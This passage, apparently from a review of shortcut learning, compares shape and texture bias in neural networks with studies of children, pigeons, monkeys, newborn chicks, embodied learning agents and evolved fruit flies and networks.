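The novel-object experiments gave learners feedback, which could change their initial preferences. The usual test for children measures only the initial preference. An experimenter shows a child an unfamiliar object, calls it a "dax", and asks which of several other objects is also a dax. One has the same shape as the first object, and others have the same texture, colour or size. From about age two, children tend to choose the object with the matching shape.

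Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, adapted this test for networks. In each trial, they ran three pictures through a network: an object, a second object with the same shape, and a third with the same texture as the first. They counted the trial as a shape choice if the second-to-last layer's activations for the first object were more similar to those for the shape match than to those for the texture match. This score includes every trial, unlike the standard cue-conflict score.

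With the standard cue-conflict images, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 chose shape in about 2% of trials. As the researchers gradually faded out the texture behind the object, every network chose shape more often. On a plain white background, the ResNet-50 chose shape slightly more often than texture, and the vision transformers chose shape in 70% to 80% of trials. A second ResNet-50, trained without labels, chose shape almost every time.

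An untrained ResNet-50 also preferred shape. This suggested that the test was partly measuring pixel overlap, because the matching shapes were in the same position. When the researchers placed the objects at random, all the networks still chose shape more often than not. But the preference was weaker for combinations of 16 new outlines and 16 new textures, and some networks preferred texture when the objects were large. With these new objects in random positions, the untrained ResNet-50 chose shape about half the time. A ResNet-50 with ordinary ImageNet training chose it more often, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that ImageNet simply teaches networks to prefer texture.

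Most of this change in the result comes from the background, as in later tests by Doshi and colleagues. Tartaglini and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used the networks' ordinary category answers on the faded images, so the pattern does not depend on comparing three pictures at a time. People still differed from the networks, mostly choosing shape even when texture covered the whole picture. Networks may have more trouble separating an object from its background.

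Tartaglini and colleagues aim for a "species-fair comparison", a phrase they take from the psychologist Chaz Firestone. Firestone's 2020 paper on comparing people with machines distinguishes performance, what a system does in a particular test, from competence, what it is capable of. A network that follows texture when texture covers everything may still be able to use shape, and a child might also do badly on a test designed for networks. Differences in performance are evidence of differences in competence only if the test does not disadvantage one learner for an unrelated reason.

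The novel-object experiments also fall short of this standard. People saw a few hundred training pictures once each, while the network was trained repeatedly on 2,000 pictures until it had learned nearly all of them. Malhotra and colleagues report that the network relied more on the second cue from the start, but they measured its progress in complete passes through the training set, and one pass already includes more pictures than any person saw. They accept that some people might switch to a more predictive cue, such as patch size, after much more practice. If people failed because of limited memory, the experiments reveal more about what people can learn under that limit than about what they perceive.

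### Pigeons and monkeys that sorted photographs

If evolution made animals attend to objects themselves, animals trained with photographs should learn about the objects in them. In 1964, Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland taught pigeons to peck at photographs that contained people and to ignore the rest. The pigeons succeeded whatever the people were wearing and wherever they appeared. They may have learned a concept of a person, but they could also have been using other features of the photographs.

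Huber, in *III. Feature Learning*, reviews evidence that animals often relied on something other than the category being taught. Monkeys that D'Amato and Van Sant had trained to pick out slides of people kept making mistakes on slides with patches of red, such as a piece of watermelon on a table. *Contextual Congruency Effect in Natural Scene Categorization* reports that the same monkeys did well on new slides after training with a large enough set. Much of that success could have come from using a cue that merely accompanied people. The mistakes are evidence that red could trigger the response, but they don't show how much the monkeys' correct answers depended on it.

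Greene tested more directly whether pigeons rely on backgrounds. The pigeons still treated previously unrewarded scenes as unrewarded after Greene added a particular person to them, and they kept responding to rewarded scenes after Greene removed that person. They had learned the photographs largely by their backgrounds, like a network that recognises cows by the pasture.

Other pigeons did learn something about people. Four birds in Vienna trained on 80 photographs, half of them with people, and then saw people pasted into scenes that had contained nobody. The two birds that had earned food by pecking at photographs with people treated these as pictures of people, even when the person was new and the scene was familiar. The two that had earned food by pecking at photographs without people gave intermediate responses. The reward scheme may therefore affect which features a pigeon uses, but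 two birds per group are too few to be sure.

The Vienna pigeons also remembered small details of individual photographs. They could often classify familiar photographs that the experimenters had cut into tiny squares and shuffled, but did much worse on shuffled photographs they had not seen before. Shuffled photographs without colour were too hard for them, even when familiar. The birds had apparently stored particular colours along with something more general about people.

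### Whether the animal sees an object

A pigeon that ignores the person in a photograph may not see a person there. In *Determining When Birds Perceive Correspondence Between Pictures and Objects*, Weisman and Spetch argue that researchers need separate evidence that birds connect a picture with the thing it shows. Screens reproduce colours for human eyes, which have three types of colour-sensitive cell, while birds have at least four. Some birds see flicker in video that looks steady to people. A pigeon close enough to peck a screen may see the picture out of focus.

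Some pigeons respond differently to pictures and to real objects. In one experiment that Weisman and Spetch describe, only one of six pigeons learned to distinguish photographs of two other pigeons, although pigeons readily tell live birds apart. In another, pigeons distinguished computer-made male and female human faces by surface texture but not by shape. This resembles the texture bias of networks, but if the pigeons saw only flat patterns, they had no particular reason to treat shape as more important than texture. Calling texture a shortcut would assume that they saw faces.

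In simpler cases, pigeons can treat a picture as equivalent to an object in some respects. *Pigeons See Correspondence Between Objects and Their Pictures* reports an experiment with two solid objects that had the same colours but different shapes. Pigeons that learned to distinguish the objects could also distinguish their pictures, and vice versa. Since the colours were the same, the birds must have used something related to shape. This doesn't establish that pigeons also connected pictures with objects when they saw the crowded photographs in the earlier experiments.

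Monkeys have eyes more like ours, but Fagot and Parron, in *Picture Perception in Birds*, argue that the same problem arises with them. They say an animal may treat a picture as a pattern unrelated to any object, confuse it with the object, or understand that it stands for the object. D'Amato and Van Sant's monkeys could have learned to respond correctly to most slides by treating them as patterns and using their colours.

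An animal's experience with the real object also seems to matter. In *Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) learn category matching in a nonidentical same-different task*, rhesus monkeys judged whether two slides showed things from the same category, with 18 categories of familiar animals and objects. The skill transferred to new pictures, and transferred better for objects the monkeys had interacted with. Most networks in this literature have been trained only on pictures, so they cannot link a photograph to earlier contact with the real object.

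All these animals had spent time among real objects before training, and experimenters can control that experience only by raising animals on fixed images from hatching or birth. Studies of wild animals misled by artificial objects avoid the problem of pictures, because the animals respond to physical things, but experimenters know even less about what those animals experienced earlier.

### Learning from several weak cues

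Photographs make it hard to tell which cues an animal uses, so Huber trained pigeons on simple line drawings that people see as faces. The drawings varied in eye spacing, forehead height, nose length and mouth position. Each feature had a value of −1, 0 or +1. A drawing belonged to one category if the sum of its four values was above zero and to the other if it was below zero.

No single feature was reliable. In the positive category, a given feature had the value +1 in 55% of drawings, 0 in 32% and −1 in 13%, and the negative category had the reverse. A pigeon that followed one feature and guessed when its value was 0 would therefore be right about 71% of the time. After three weeks, the two birds that completed the training separated the categories almost perfectly. For one of them, this equation predicted the number of pecks well:

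$$\text{pecks} = 10.69 + 3.17e + 3.51b + 3.26n + 4.97c ,$$

where $e$, $b$, $n$ and $c$ are the values for the eyes, forehead, nose and mouth. All four features had similar weights, though the mouth counted somewhat more. The birds may also have remembered some individual drawings, which they had seen up to 53 times.

These pigeons combined several cues, whereas most people in the novel-object experiments settled on one. This difference may come from the tasks rather than the species. A pigeon that used only one feature of the drawings would have gone without food on many trials, while a person who used only shape would have been right at least 84% of the time. The pigeons also had no reason to see the drawings as faces, since the task only required them to learn four lengths and positions in a pattern, all of which helped them get food.

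## Newborn chicks and networks raised on the same images

Experimenters can control what a chick sees before a test. A chick can walk and feed itself within hours of hatching, so an experimenter can hatch it in darkness, keep it away from its mother, and test it either at once or after a fixed visual experience. Nobody could do this to a human baby. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of research on animals that are independent from birth, points out that what babies understand at a few months old could be either unlearned or learned very early.

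Chicks also show preferences without training. They become attached to the first conspicuous object they see, usually their mother, and follow it around. This attachment, called imprinting, lets researchers measure recognition by how long a chick stays near an object.

### What untaught chicks prefer

A predisposition is a preference or expectation that is present before the relevant experience. In *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005) looked for one by showing 765 chicks animations of 13 points of light. In one, the points followed the joints of a walking hen. In others, they turned together like a solid object or moved at random. A "scrambled hen" kept each point's own movement but shifted its position by a centimetre, so that people no longer saw a hen. The last animation showed a walking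 cat.

The chicks hatched in the dark and spent half an hour there on a treadmill, because earlier work had found that predispositions develop only after physical activity. Each then had six minutes in a runway with a different animation at each end. The chicks stayed longer near the walking hen than near the solid or random motion, but they did not prefer it to the scrambled hen or the cat. Vallortigara and colleagues conclude that chicks respond to semi-rigid motion, in which some points, such as two on the same limb, stay a fixed distance apart while their distance from other points varies.

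A chick that follows this cue will approach a cat. The cue still works because the first animal a chick sees is nearly always its mother, and the chick then learns the details of how she moves through imprinting. So evolved perception, too, can rely on a crude cue that works in the animal's usual surroundings.

The preference is also weak. Based on the published statistics, the type of alternative (solid, random or scrambled) appears to explain only about 4% of the variation in how long chicks stayed near the hen. Queen Mary University of London's *Unsupervised strategies for naive animals* describes early predispositions in general as weak and plastic, unlike fixed-action patterns, which are strong and inflexible.

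Chicks have a clearer preference for faces. In *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011) gave 40 chicks and 13 human newborns a choice between a photograph of a woman's face and a scrambled version with the same colours and the same mixture of coarse and fine detail. The chicks had lived in lit cages for a day or so but had never seen a face. Of the 40, 29 went to the face first, and on average the chicks spent 71% of their choosing time near it. The babies spent 78% of their looking time on it. The effect size (Cohen's d, a difference measured in standard deviations) is about 0.6 for the chicks and 1.5 for the babies. However, the babies were one to five days old and had already seen faces.

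The scrambled picture also lacked the symmetry and outline of an object, so this experiment alone can't show that the chicks responded to a face. In earlier experiments reviewed by Rosa Salva and colleagues, chicks preferred a stuffed jungle fowl to a box covered with randomly arranged pieces of its pelt, so texture alone didn't explain the preference. But they were equally drawn to a stuffed duck, a stuffed polecat, and a fowl with its parts put together wrongly. A fowl's head alone attracted them as much as the whole bird. The preference therefore seems to depend on a rough arrangement of features in the head. According to a leading theory, chicks have a built-in template of three dark blobs in a triangle on an oval.

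The evidence for some claims about untaught chicks is much weaker. In *Innate sensitivity to face-to-face biological motion*, Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues (2024) showed 240 chicks two pairs of point-light hens for half an hour, one pair face to face and the other back to back. The chicks were no more likely to approach the facing pair first. Over the whole test, the 129 females spent slightly more time near the facing pair (d = 0.2, p = 0.03), while the males had no preference (d = 0.01). The difference between the sexes only just reached significance, and the researchers estimated that the test had 60% power to detect the females' preference.

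Zanon and colleagues argue that the biological meaning of the facing pair must matter, because a simple visual cue would not have attracted only females. But female chicks are more sociable than males, so they might also respond more to a simple cue. The paper suggests one such cue, walking direction. Chicks tend to align themselves with the direction a point-light hen is walking, which would lead them towards the facing pair and away from the other pair, whether or not they saw an interaction.

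### Rebuilding the chick's world

Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University uses controlled rearing to study what chicks learn from a fixed visual experience. Each chick lives alone in a chamber where the only objects are virtual ones on two screens at opposite ends. Cameras track the chick day and night, which gives the researchers hundreds of trials per bird.

In an experiment Wood published in 2013, each chick spent its first week with a single object that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, one screen showed this object from 12 ranges of viewpoint, 11 of them new, and the other showed an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour. The unfamiliar object always appeared from the viewpoint at which the chick had seen its own object, so in most trials it was the closer match, pixel by pixel, to what the chick had grown up with. The chicks still scored 79%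 with familiar viewpoints and 69% with new ones, where chance was 50%.

To give networks the same experience, the laboratory rebuilt the chamber in a video-game engine and recorded images from a camera moving around inside. Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021), in *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, trained convolutional networks without labels on 10,000 of these images, all of one object. With the best training methods, the networks recognised the object from new viewpoints about as well as the chicks did.

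A convolutional network starts with a structure suited to images, which might explain its success. Pandey, Wood and Wood, in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023), therefore repeated the experiment with vision transformers, which have less built-in spatial structure. They trained the main network to treat images close together in time as similar. For frame $t$, the loss was

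$$\ell_t=-\log\frac{e^{s(z_t,z_{t+1})/\tau}+e^{s(z_t,z_{t+2})/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq t}e^{s(z_t,z_k)/\tau}} ,$$

where $z_t$ is the network's activations for that frame, $s$ measures how similar two sets of activations are, and $\tau$ is a constant. The sum covers the other frames in the same training batch. The loss falls when the activations for a frame become more like those for the next two frames and less like those for the rest. Frames were a tenth of a second apart, so successive frames usually showed the object from slightly different angles, and the network learned to give these similar activations.

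After training on 80,000 images, the transformers matched or beat the chicks. Untrained transformers did worst, and accuracy rose with the number of training images, so the networks must have learned much of what they needed from the simulated chamber. Convolutional networks trained on adjacent frames did about 7% better than the transformers.

*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that the networks that learned from time resembled chicks in more than their average scores, because they also tended to succeed and fail at the same viewpoints. *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains* (2024) found that neither chicks nor transformers learned to recognise objects when reared with line drawings instead of normal objects, but convolutional networks did. Their success made the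 convolutional networks poorer models of a chick in this experiment. The chicks' failure to learn objects from lines alone also complicates the idea that animals naturally attend to form.

### Agents that have to act

The networks in these experiments received recorded images and never had to approach anything. In the laboratory's "newborn embodied Turing test", a learning program controls a simulated chick's body. The program passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of real chicks in the same chamber.

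In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 312 agents with reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its actions to earn more reward. Each agent's reward came from one of three measures of how novel its view was. All the chicks imprinted on their object, but only 37% of the agents came to prefer theirs to a blank screen. In the viewpoint test, 87% of the chicks recognised their object across new views, compared with 5% of the agents. Another 21% of the agents preferred the unfamiliar object, which looked more like what they had seen in training.

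A second test, which varied backgrounds, closely resembles the problem of the cow and the pasture. *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* (Garimella, Pak and colleagues, 2024) used an earlier experiment in which 35 chicks grew up with one rotating object in front of one still background picture. Object and background always appeared together, so a chick could not learn from how often they appeared which of the two mattered. In some test trials, the familiar object appeared on a new background while a new object appeared on the familiar one. The chicks recognised their object in every combination, with effect sizes above 1.2.

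This time, the agents earned a reward in proportion to how much of their view the object filled, and nearly all of them learned to approach it. But none could recognise it independently of its background. When both objects appeared on the familiar background, or both on new ones, the basic agents performed at chance. Agents also failed when Garimella and colleagues gave them larger visual networks, a memory for recent images, an artificial retina that responded to change, or ten times as much training. So did agents with visual networks that other researchers had already trained on large collections of images, including DINOv2, which did well on the visual anagrams.

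Parts of the pretrained networks did separate the object from the background, so the agents had this information but failed to use it, much like the networks trained on Waterbirds.

### Why the results conflict

The two kinds of experiment seem to lead to opposite conclusions about whether networks can learn what chicks learn from the same surroundings. But the experiments differ in several ways, which the table shows for the viewpoint test.

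| | Chicks | Networks given recorded images | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the views | The chick's own movements | A separate agent's movements | The agent's own movements |
| What drives learning | Imprinting, among other things | Similarity between adjacent frames | Reward for novelty |
| Amount of training | Roughly 3 million images in a week | 80,000 images, used 100 times each | 1 million time steps |
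| Measure of recognition | Time near each object | A classifier trained with labels | Time near each object |

The figure for chicks assumes that a brain learns from one image every tenth of a second and that the chick sleeps half the time. This estimate is very rough, but a lack of images is unlikely to explain the agents' failure, since the agents had far more distinct views than the networks that succeeded.

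The difference in how recognition was measured matters more. To test a network, Pandey and colleagues trained a simple classifier on its activations, using labelled images of both objects from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges, and tested it on the twelfth. A chick gets no labels and first sees the unfamiliar object during the test. The transformers still did about as well as the chicks when the classifier was trained on only one viewpoint range, but it had labelled images of both objects. A version with no labels at any stage scored above chance, a weaker result than matching the chicks.

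These experiments show that the chick's surroundings contain enough information for a network to represent an object consistently across viewpoints, but not that the network would use this representation to choose between two objects. Because other networks had learned suitable visual features in the same chambers, Pak and colleagues suspect that their agents struggled with memory, decisions and action rather than vision. But their agents' visual networks had only two convolutional layers and learned from a different objective, so poor vision could also have contributed. The later failure of agents with large pretrained networks is better evidence that the difficulty was in using the features, although those agents faced the background test as well as new viewpoints.

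Reward is another likely cause. An agent that seeks novelty has little reason to stay with the one object it has always known, whereas imprinting makes a chick stay with it. The reward in the background experiment was closer to imprinting, but it still gave the agents no reason to tell the object from the background. Whenever an agent approached the screen, the object grew larger in its view, whether the agent was following the object or the background. As with any perfectly predictive shortcut, relying on the background caused no errors that training could correct.

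The chicks had no such errors to learn from either, so something else must have led them to the object, and Garimella and colleagues suggest it was motion. The object turned while the background stayed still, and human infants can group parts that move together before they can group them by colour or shape. The absence of motion could also help explain why Greene's pigeons, which were looking at still photographs, relied on backgrounds. The artificial retina was meant to give the agents the same motion cue, but it worked by comparing successive images. It could isolate a moving object only while the agent stood still, because the background also changed when the agent walked.

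The networks trained on adjacent frames had learned in plain white chambers, so their success with new viewpoints doesn't imply that they would pass the background test. In that test, chicks and agents had closely matched surroundings and faced the same choices, yet the chicks relied on the object and the agents on the background. Differences in the number of pictures or the variety of scenes can't easily explain this. But the result doesn't show that gradient descent is the cause, because the chicks also differed from the agents in starting structure, body and motivation.

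### Hidden objects that change places

If chicks learn to see by fitting whatever experience they receive, chicks raised in a world with strange rules should come to expect those rules. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction with object permanence, the expectation that an object continues to exist while hidden and does not jump from place to place.

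Eight chicks were first raised with an object that was never hidden from view. In the test, two screens rose from the floor of the virtual room, and the object moved behind one of them and stayed there for two minutes. The chicks spent more time near the correct screen (d = 2.31). In a harder version, a screen slid in front of the object and carried it, out of sight, to one side. The chicks again favoured the correct screen (d = 1.45), though their preference faded after the first minute in both versions.

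In the second experiment, eight more chicks spent four days watching an object go behind one of two screens and reappear when the screens dropped. For four chicks, it reappeared where it had vanished, and for the other four, it always reappeared behind the opposite screen. Both patterns were perfectly predictable, and each chick saw thousands of these events. In the test, the screens stayed up. If the chicks that had seen the object switch screens had learned that rule, they should have gone to the opposite screen. All four instead went to the screen where the object had vanished, as did the other chicks. The effect sizes were 2.00 and 2.29.

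Only four chicks were raised in each world, but each chick completed about 1,660 trials, and each one's preference in the first minute was significant on its own. The result is therefore unlikely to be noise, although other chicks might behave differently.

It is less clear what the chicks expected. A chick that goes to the last place it saw its object would pass the second experiment without any idea of where the object is now. The sliding screen in the first experiment counts against this explanation, because the object ended up away from where it had disappeared. But a chick could still have passed by following the screen that had covered the object. The researchers also did not use the sliding screen with chicks from the strange world. Those chicks had little to gain from learning the strange rule, because the object always came back whatever they did.

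Other research suggests that the ability is limited. *Thinking chickens*, a review of chicken cognition, reports that young chicks have trouble predicting where an imprinted ball will come to rest from the direction it was moving before it disappeared. *Young domestic chicks spontaneously represent the absence of objects* describes a proposed mechanism that would fit this uneven performance, a kind of mental marker that stays attached to an object's location after something hides it. Such a marker would track where an object is without requiring general knowledge of how objects behave.

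Experience can also weaken the expectation. Wood and colleagues note that chicks raised with objects that visibly jump from place to place later do worse on tests of object permanence. Hidden jumps apparently do not have the same effect.

### General learning or specific expectations

The same laboratory has published evidence for two accounts of how newborn animals see. In the first, a newborn's visual system is a general learner with no built-in knowledge of objects or space. Pandey and colleagues argued for this view in 2024, calling such systems "space-time fitters" because they gradually adapt to patterns in what they see over space and time. The success of transformers in the simulated chamber supports this account. In the second, newborns start with specific expectations that guide or limit what they learn. The chicks' preferences for faces and semi-rigid motion fit this account, as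 does their failure to learn that hidden objects change places.

Both accounts could be partly right if a chick's visual experience begins before it hatches. Cells in the developing retina produce bursts of activity that spread in waves, even in darkness. Wood and colleagues point out that these waves resemble objects, because each is a connected patch that moves along a continuous path. They suggest, only as a possible explanation, that a general learner trained on these waves might come to expect continuous motion before it saw an object. If a critical period then ended that part of its learning, later evidence would have little effect.

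The laboratory has since tested part of the idea. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) trained small transformers on up to 160,000 images of retinal waves, simulated with settings based on recordings from chicks. They again trained the networks to produce similar activations for adjacent frames, then examined them without training them on real objects.

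The early layers had become sensitive to the orientation of lines. In the later layers, activations were more alike for two objects that shared only their shape than for two that shared only their colour. Untrained networks had grouped the objects by colour. The later layers also responded to larger areas of the image, as later stages do in animal visual systems. None of this happened when the researchers scrambled the order of the frames, so the networks had learned from how the waves moved and not just from how they looked.

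The preference for shape may not be very impressive. Retinal waves carry no information about the colours of objects, so training on them does little to make a network separate images by colour. The test was also much easier than the cue-conflict images because it used plain colours instead of textures. Still, the result shows that a network can learn to group objects by shape without having seen any objects, which makes it harder to treat such a preference in a newborn animal as proof of built-in knowledge about objects.

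Pandey and colleagues go further and argue that we can explain how newborn visual systems are organised without giving genes a central role. Their result shows that genes need not specify each of these features separately. But genes help build the retina that produces the waves, so natural selection could still influence what a visual system learns before birth by changing the waves.

The experiment leaves the most specific predispositions unexplained. Nothing in a moving patch of activity obviously resembles three dark blobs on an oval, or the way a hen's legs move in relation to her body. The researchers also did not test whether the networks predict that hidden objects will stay where they were. They could test this by training a network on retinal waves, raising it in the world where hidden objects change places, and then checking which screen it predicts the object is behind.

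## Experiments that evolve learners

Chicks hatch with their preferences, so a rearing experiment can reveal those preferences but not how they evolved. To test whether selection can change which cues animals learn about, researchers have to control a population's surroundings for many generations. They have done this with fruit flies, and other groups have tried something similar with artificial networks. The idea behind the fly experiment came from research on rats.

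### Taste and illness, light and shock

In the 1950s, John Garcia was studying low doses of radiation, which seemed to have little effect on rats except that they drank less. They drank less in the radiation chamber, where the water came in plastic bottles, but not in their home cages, where the bottles were glass. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (Domjan, 2015) recounts how this led Garcia to suspect the taste of the water. When Garcia's team added saccharin to the water in the chamber, the rats' drinking fell sharply.

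Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, went on to compare taste with other cues. Each lick at a drinking spout delivered saccharin-flavoured water and set off a light and a noise, so the taste and the audiovisual cue predicted what came next equally well. The researchers then gave some rats a foot shock and made others ill with radiation or an injection of lithium. After several trials, they tested the taste and the audiovisual cue separately. The shocked rats avoided the light and noise much more than the taste, while the rats that had been ill did the opposite.

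The reversal means that no single number can describe how available a cue is to a rat, because that depends on what the cue has to predict. In the artificial data of Hermann and colleagues, by contrast, a feature's availability was the same whatever the label meant. The rats' behavior can't be explained by taste simply being more salient, since both groups would then have avoided taste more than light and noise. Nor can it be explained by illness simply being a stronger punishment than shock, since the rats that had been ill would then have avoided both cues more.

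A weakness of the original experiment was that every rat received a cue together with a punishment. A shock might make a rat wary of any light or sound for a while, and illness might make it wary of tastes, without the rat having learned to connect the cue with the punishment. Domjan and a student, Van Miller, found that both effects exist but are brief. Shock made rats avoid an unfamiliar light or noise immediately afterwards but not five minutes later. Illness made them avoid saccharin 35 minutes after the injection but not six hours after.

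Miller and Domjan then designed an experiment in which these effects could not matter. Each rat had a single trial, in which licking the spout produced either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin, followed by illness, shock or a harmless injection. The next day, the rats that had been shocked were made ill with lithium and those that had been ill were shocked, so both groups had experienced both. In a test four days later, rats almost completely stopped drinking if their trial had paired saccharin with illness or light with shock. The other two pairings produced no sign of learning.

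Psychologists call this prepared learning, an evolved readiness to learn some associations more easily than others. The usual explanation, repeated in *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning*, is that illness in nature is far more likely to follow a particular taste than a particular light or sound. This is plausible, but nobody measured how well tastes predicted poisoning for the ancestors of laboratory rats. The biologist Aimee Dunlap called such explanations "nothing more than Monday morning quarterbacking" (quoted in Lopez, 2014, *UMSL scholar examines evolution of learning*).

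### Flies in worlds with different reliable cues

Dunlap and David Stephens tested the explanation in a 2014 paper, *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*. According to Lopez, the key variable in their model is the statistical reliability of the association between a stimulus, an action and its consequence. Dunlap and Stephens set these reliabilities themselves.

A simplified version illustrates how reliability could shape learning. Suppose a fly has to lay its eggs on one of two surfaces that differ in colour and odour, and one of them contains quinine, a bitter substance that flies avoid. The fly has met quinine once before, with a particular colour and odour. Let $r_o$ be the probability that the same odour marks the quinine surface again, and $r_c$ the probability that the same colour does. A fly that learned about the odour chooses correctly with probability $r_o$, and one that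 learned about the colour does so with probability $r_c$. Learning about a cue with a reliability of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Now suppose that a correct choice leaves two surviving offspring and a wrong one leaves one, so that a fly averages $1+r$. With $r_o = 0.9$ and $r_c = 0.6$, flies that learn about odour outbreed flies that learn about colour by a factor of

$$\frac{1+r_o}{1+r_c}=\frac{1.9}{1.6}\approx 1.19$$

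in each generation. Over 40 generations, this multiplies their relative numbers by nearly a thousand. If one fly in a thousand had started out as an odour learner, about half of the population would be odour learners by the end. Real flies reproduce sexually and many genes affect their learning, so the true course would be less simple, but a moderate difference in reliability can clearly have a large effect within an experiment of practical length.

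Dunlap's doctoral thesis, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), describes what appears to be the same experiment. She varied the reliability of odour and colour in every combination and let the fly populations evolve for 40 generations. The flies explored at their own pace, with quinine added to one kind of surface. Populations where odour had been reliable came to learn better about odour than about colour, and the reverse happened where colour had been reliable.

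This is the most direct evidence that selection can set the salience of a cue. As in the rat experiment, the preference reverses, so it can't be due to flies finding odours easier in general. Here the experimenters also controlled the proposed cause and watched the difference appear in populations of one species. In the terms Hermann and colleagues use for networks, cues that were more predictive for the ancestors became more available to their descendants.

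*Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities* suggests how such a change could happen without a new way of learning. It explains prepared learning as the result of selection on how quickly an ordinary associative mechanism strengthens or weakens its connections for different kinds of information. A fly whose associations with odour strengthen faster would behave much like a network whose input amplifies one of two features. The fly results fit this account, but they also fit sharper senses or longer-lasting memories. Dunlap's laboratory later used some of its evolved populations to study memory mechanisms and gene expression. The laboratory's web page *experimental evolution of cognition* (Cognition on the Wing) reports that it lost its evolved populations in the pandemic shutdown.

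The result is weaker evidence that evolution leads animals to attend to core features. Quinine made the surfaces bitter, while colour and odour were only signs that the experimenters had paired with it, and selection favoured whichever sign had worked. This is what the theory predicts for shortcuts that stay reliable. Flies also sense colour and odour with different organs, which may make it easy for selection to strengthen learning about one without affecting the other. Shape and texture are both sensed through the eyes, and the experiment doesn't show whether selection could act on them separately as easily.

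### When learning itself evolves

Selection can also produce a fixed preference that needs no learning. In another experiment, Dunlap-Lehtilä let flies evolve for 30 generations while varying how reliable a fly's experience was and how constant the best action was over time. Together, these determined whether learning or non-learning evolved.

If one surface is the better choice in a fraction $f$ of cases, a fly with an inborn preference for it is right with probability $f$. A fly that relies on its own experience is right with probability $r$. If learning has no other disadvantages, it is the better strategy only when $r$ is greater than $f$. Chicks fit this pattern, since they prefer faces without being taught to but have to learn what their own mother looks like, which varies from one brood to the next.

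Prepared learning lies between a fixed preference and an equal readiness to learn anything. Selection can also improve learning more broadly. *Origins of Knowledge* notes that other researchers have bred flies with better odour learning. In one such experiment, flies became markedly better within 20 generations at associating the flavour of an egg-laying surface with quinine. A better memory for everything could explain an improvement like this, but not the reversal between two cues in the fly populations of Dunlap and Stephens.

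Wild species also differ in what they learn, but the causes are much harder to identify. *Species differences in learning about gustatory and visual stimuli* (Burns and Saltz, 2024) compared two fruit fly species that diverged between 250,000 and 413,000 years ago. *Drosophila simulans* lives on many kinds of fruit over a wide area. *Drosophila sechellia* lives only in the Seychelles, almost entirely on noni, a fruit toxic to other flies. The researchers measured each fly's preference between plain food and imitation noni, or between striped and zigzag surroundings. They then added quinine to one option for a time, removed it, and measured the preference again.

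*D. simulans* showed no evidence of learning in any version of the test. *D. sechellia* learned to avoid the food that had contained quinine but, to the researchers' surprise, became more attracted to the pattern that had accompanied it. The difference between the species therefore depended on the type of cue, but reliability theory doesn't obviously predict an attraction to a sign of bitterness. Earlier work found that both species learn to avoid odours that have accompanied an electric shock, so *D. simulans* can learn in other circumstances. The two species also differ in diet, range and population history, any of which could have affected their learning. Burns and Saltz did not try to identify the evolutionary cause, which would require an experiment that changes reliability and holds the rest constant.

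### What can pass through a genome

An animal's genes can't list every connection in its brain. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each carrying up to two bits, so it can hold about 6 billion bits. The human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Even at one bit per connection, a list would need more than 16,000 times as many bits as the genome can hold.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and argues that genes have to encode general rules for wiring a brain. If so, the bottleneck is a source of inductive bias. Selection can pass on a predisposition with a short description, such as a preference for three dark blobs on an oval, far more easily than a detailed catalogue of objects. But many shortcuts also have short descriptions, so a predisposition that is easy to pass on may not pick out a core feature.

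Shuvaev and colleagues built such a bottleneck into artificial networks by generating their starting weights from a compressed code. Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025) write in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* that this compression sped up training, but that the networks also passed on weights they had learned. Animals don't genetically inherit what their parents learned, so a rat that has been poisoned doesn't pass on its memory of the taste this way.

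### Evolved starting weights

Midler and Pan Vazquez tried to separate inheritance from learning. In each generation, their program briefly trained a copy of each network by gradient descent and scored the trained copy. It then took the initial weights of the best-scoring networks and added random noise to them to produce the next generation. A network's training therefore affected whether it had offspring, but not what they inherited. This should favour weights that are good starting points for learning, whether or not they perform well before training.

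The first task was to balance a pole on a moving platform for up to 1,000 time steps. Networks trained only by gradient descent and networks evolved only by selection both reached the maximum. After 2,000 generations of combined gradient descent and selection, networks with the evolved starting weights kept the pole up for an average of 5.3 steps, no better than the 6.9 steps of an untrained network. But their left-or-right outputs matched those of successful networks more often than chance would predict.

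In a second task, networks learned which attributes belong to which plants and animals. The combined procedure again produced no improvement during 4,000 generations. The benefit appeared when Midler and Pan Vazquez then trained networks from different generations by ordinary gradient descent. An unevolved network needed an average of 1,597 passes through the data to reach a set standard, and one from the last generation needed 148. Evolution did not reduce the total amount of training, since every network in every generation had already gone through a round of it.

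Evolution also changed the order of learning. A network that starts from random weights first separates plants from animals, then birds from fish, and only later the individual items. The evolved networks learned to make all these distinctions at the same time. So their starting weights carried an inductive bias that was not visible in their initial performance.

It is uncertain how much of this was due to selection. eLife published two reviews with *Evolution imposes an inductive bias*, and the first reviewer called the method incomplete. The reviewer asked for a comparison in which a single network repeatedly receives a little training and some random noise, without selection, to find out what selection adds. The reviewer also found it implausible that evolution could pass on an entire set of weights, the problem that the genomic bottleneck describes. Midler and Pan Vazquez left this bottleneck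 out. Shuvaev and colleagues included it, but they let learned weights pass between generations, which Midler and Pan Vazquez prevented.

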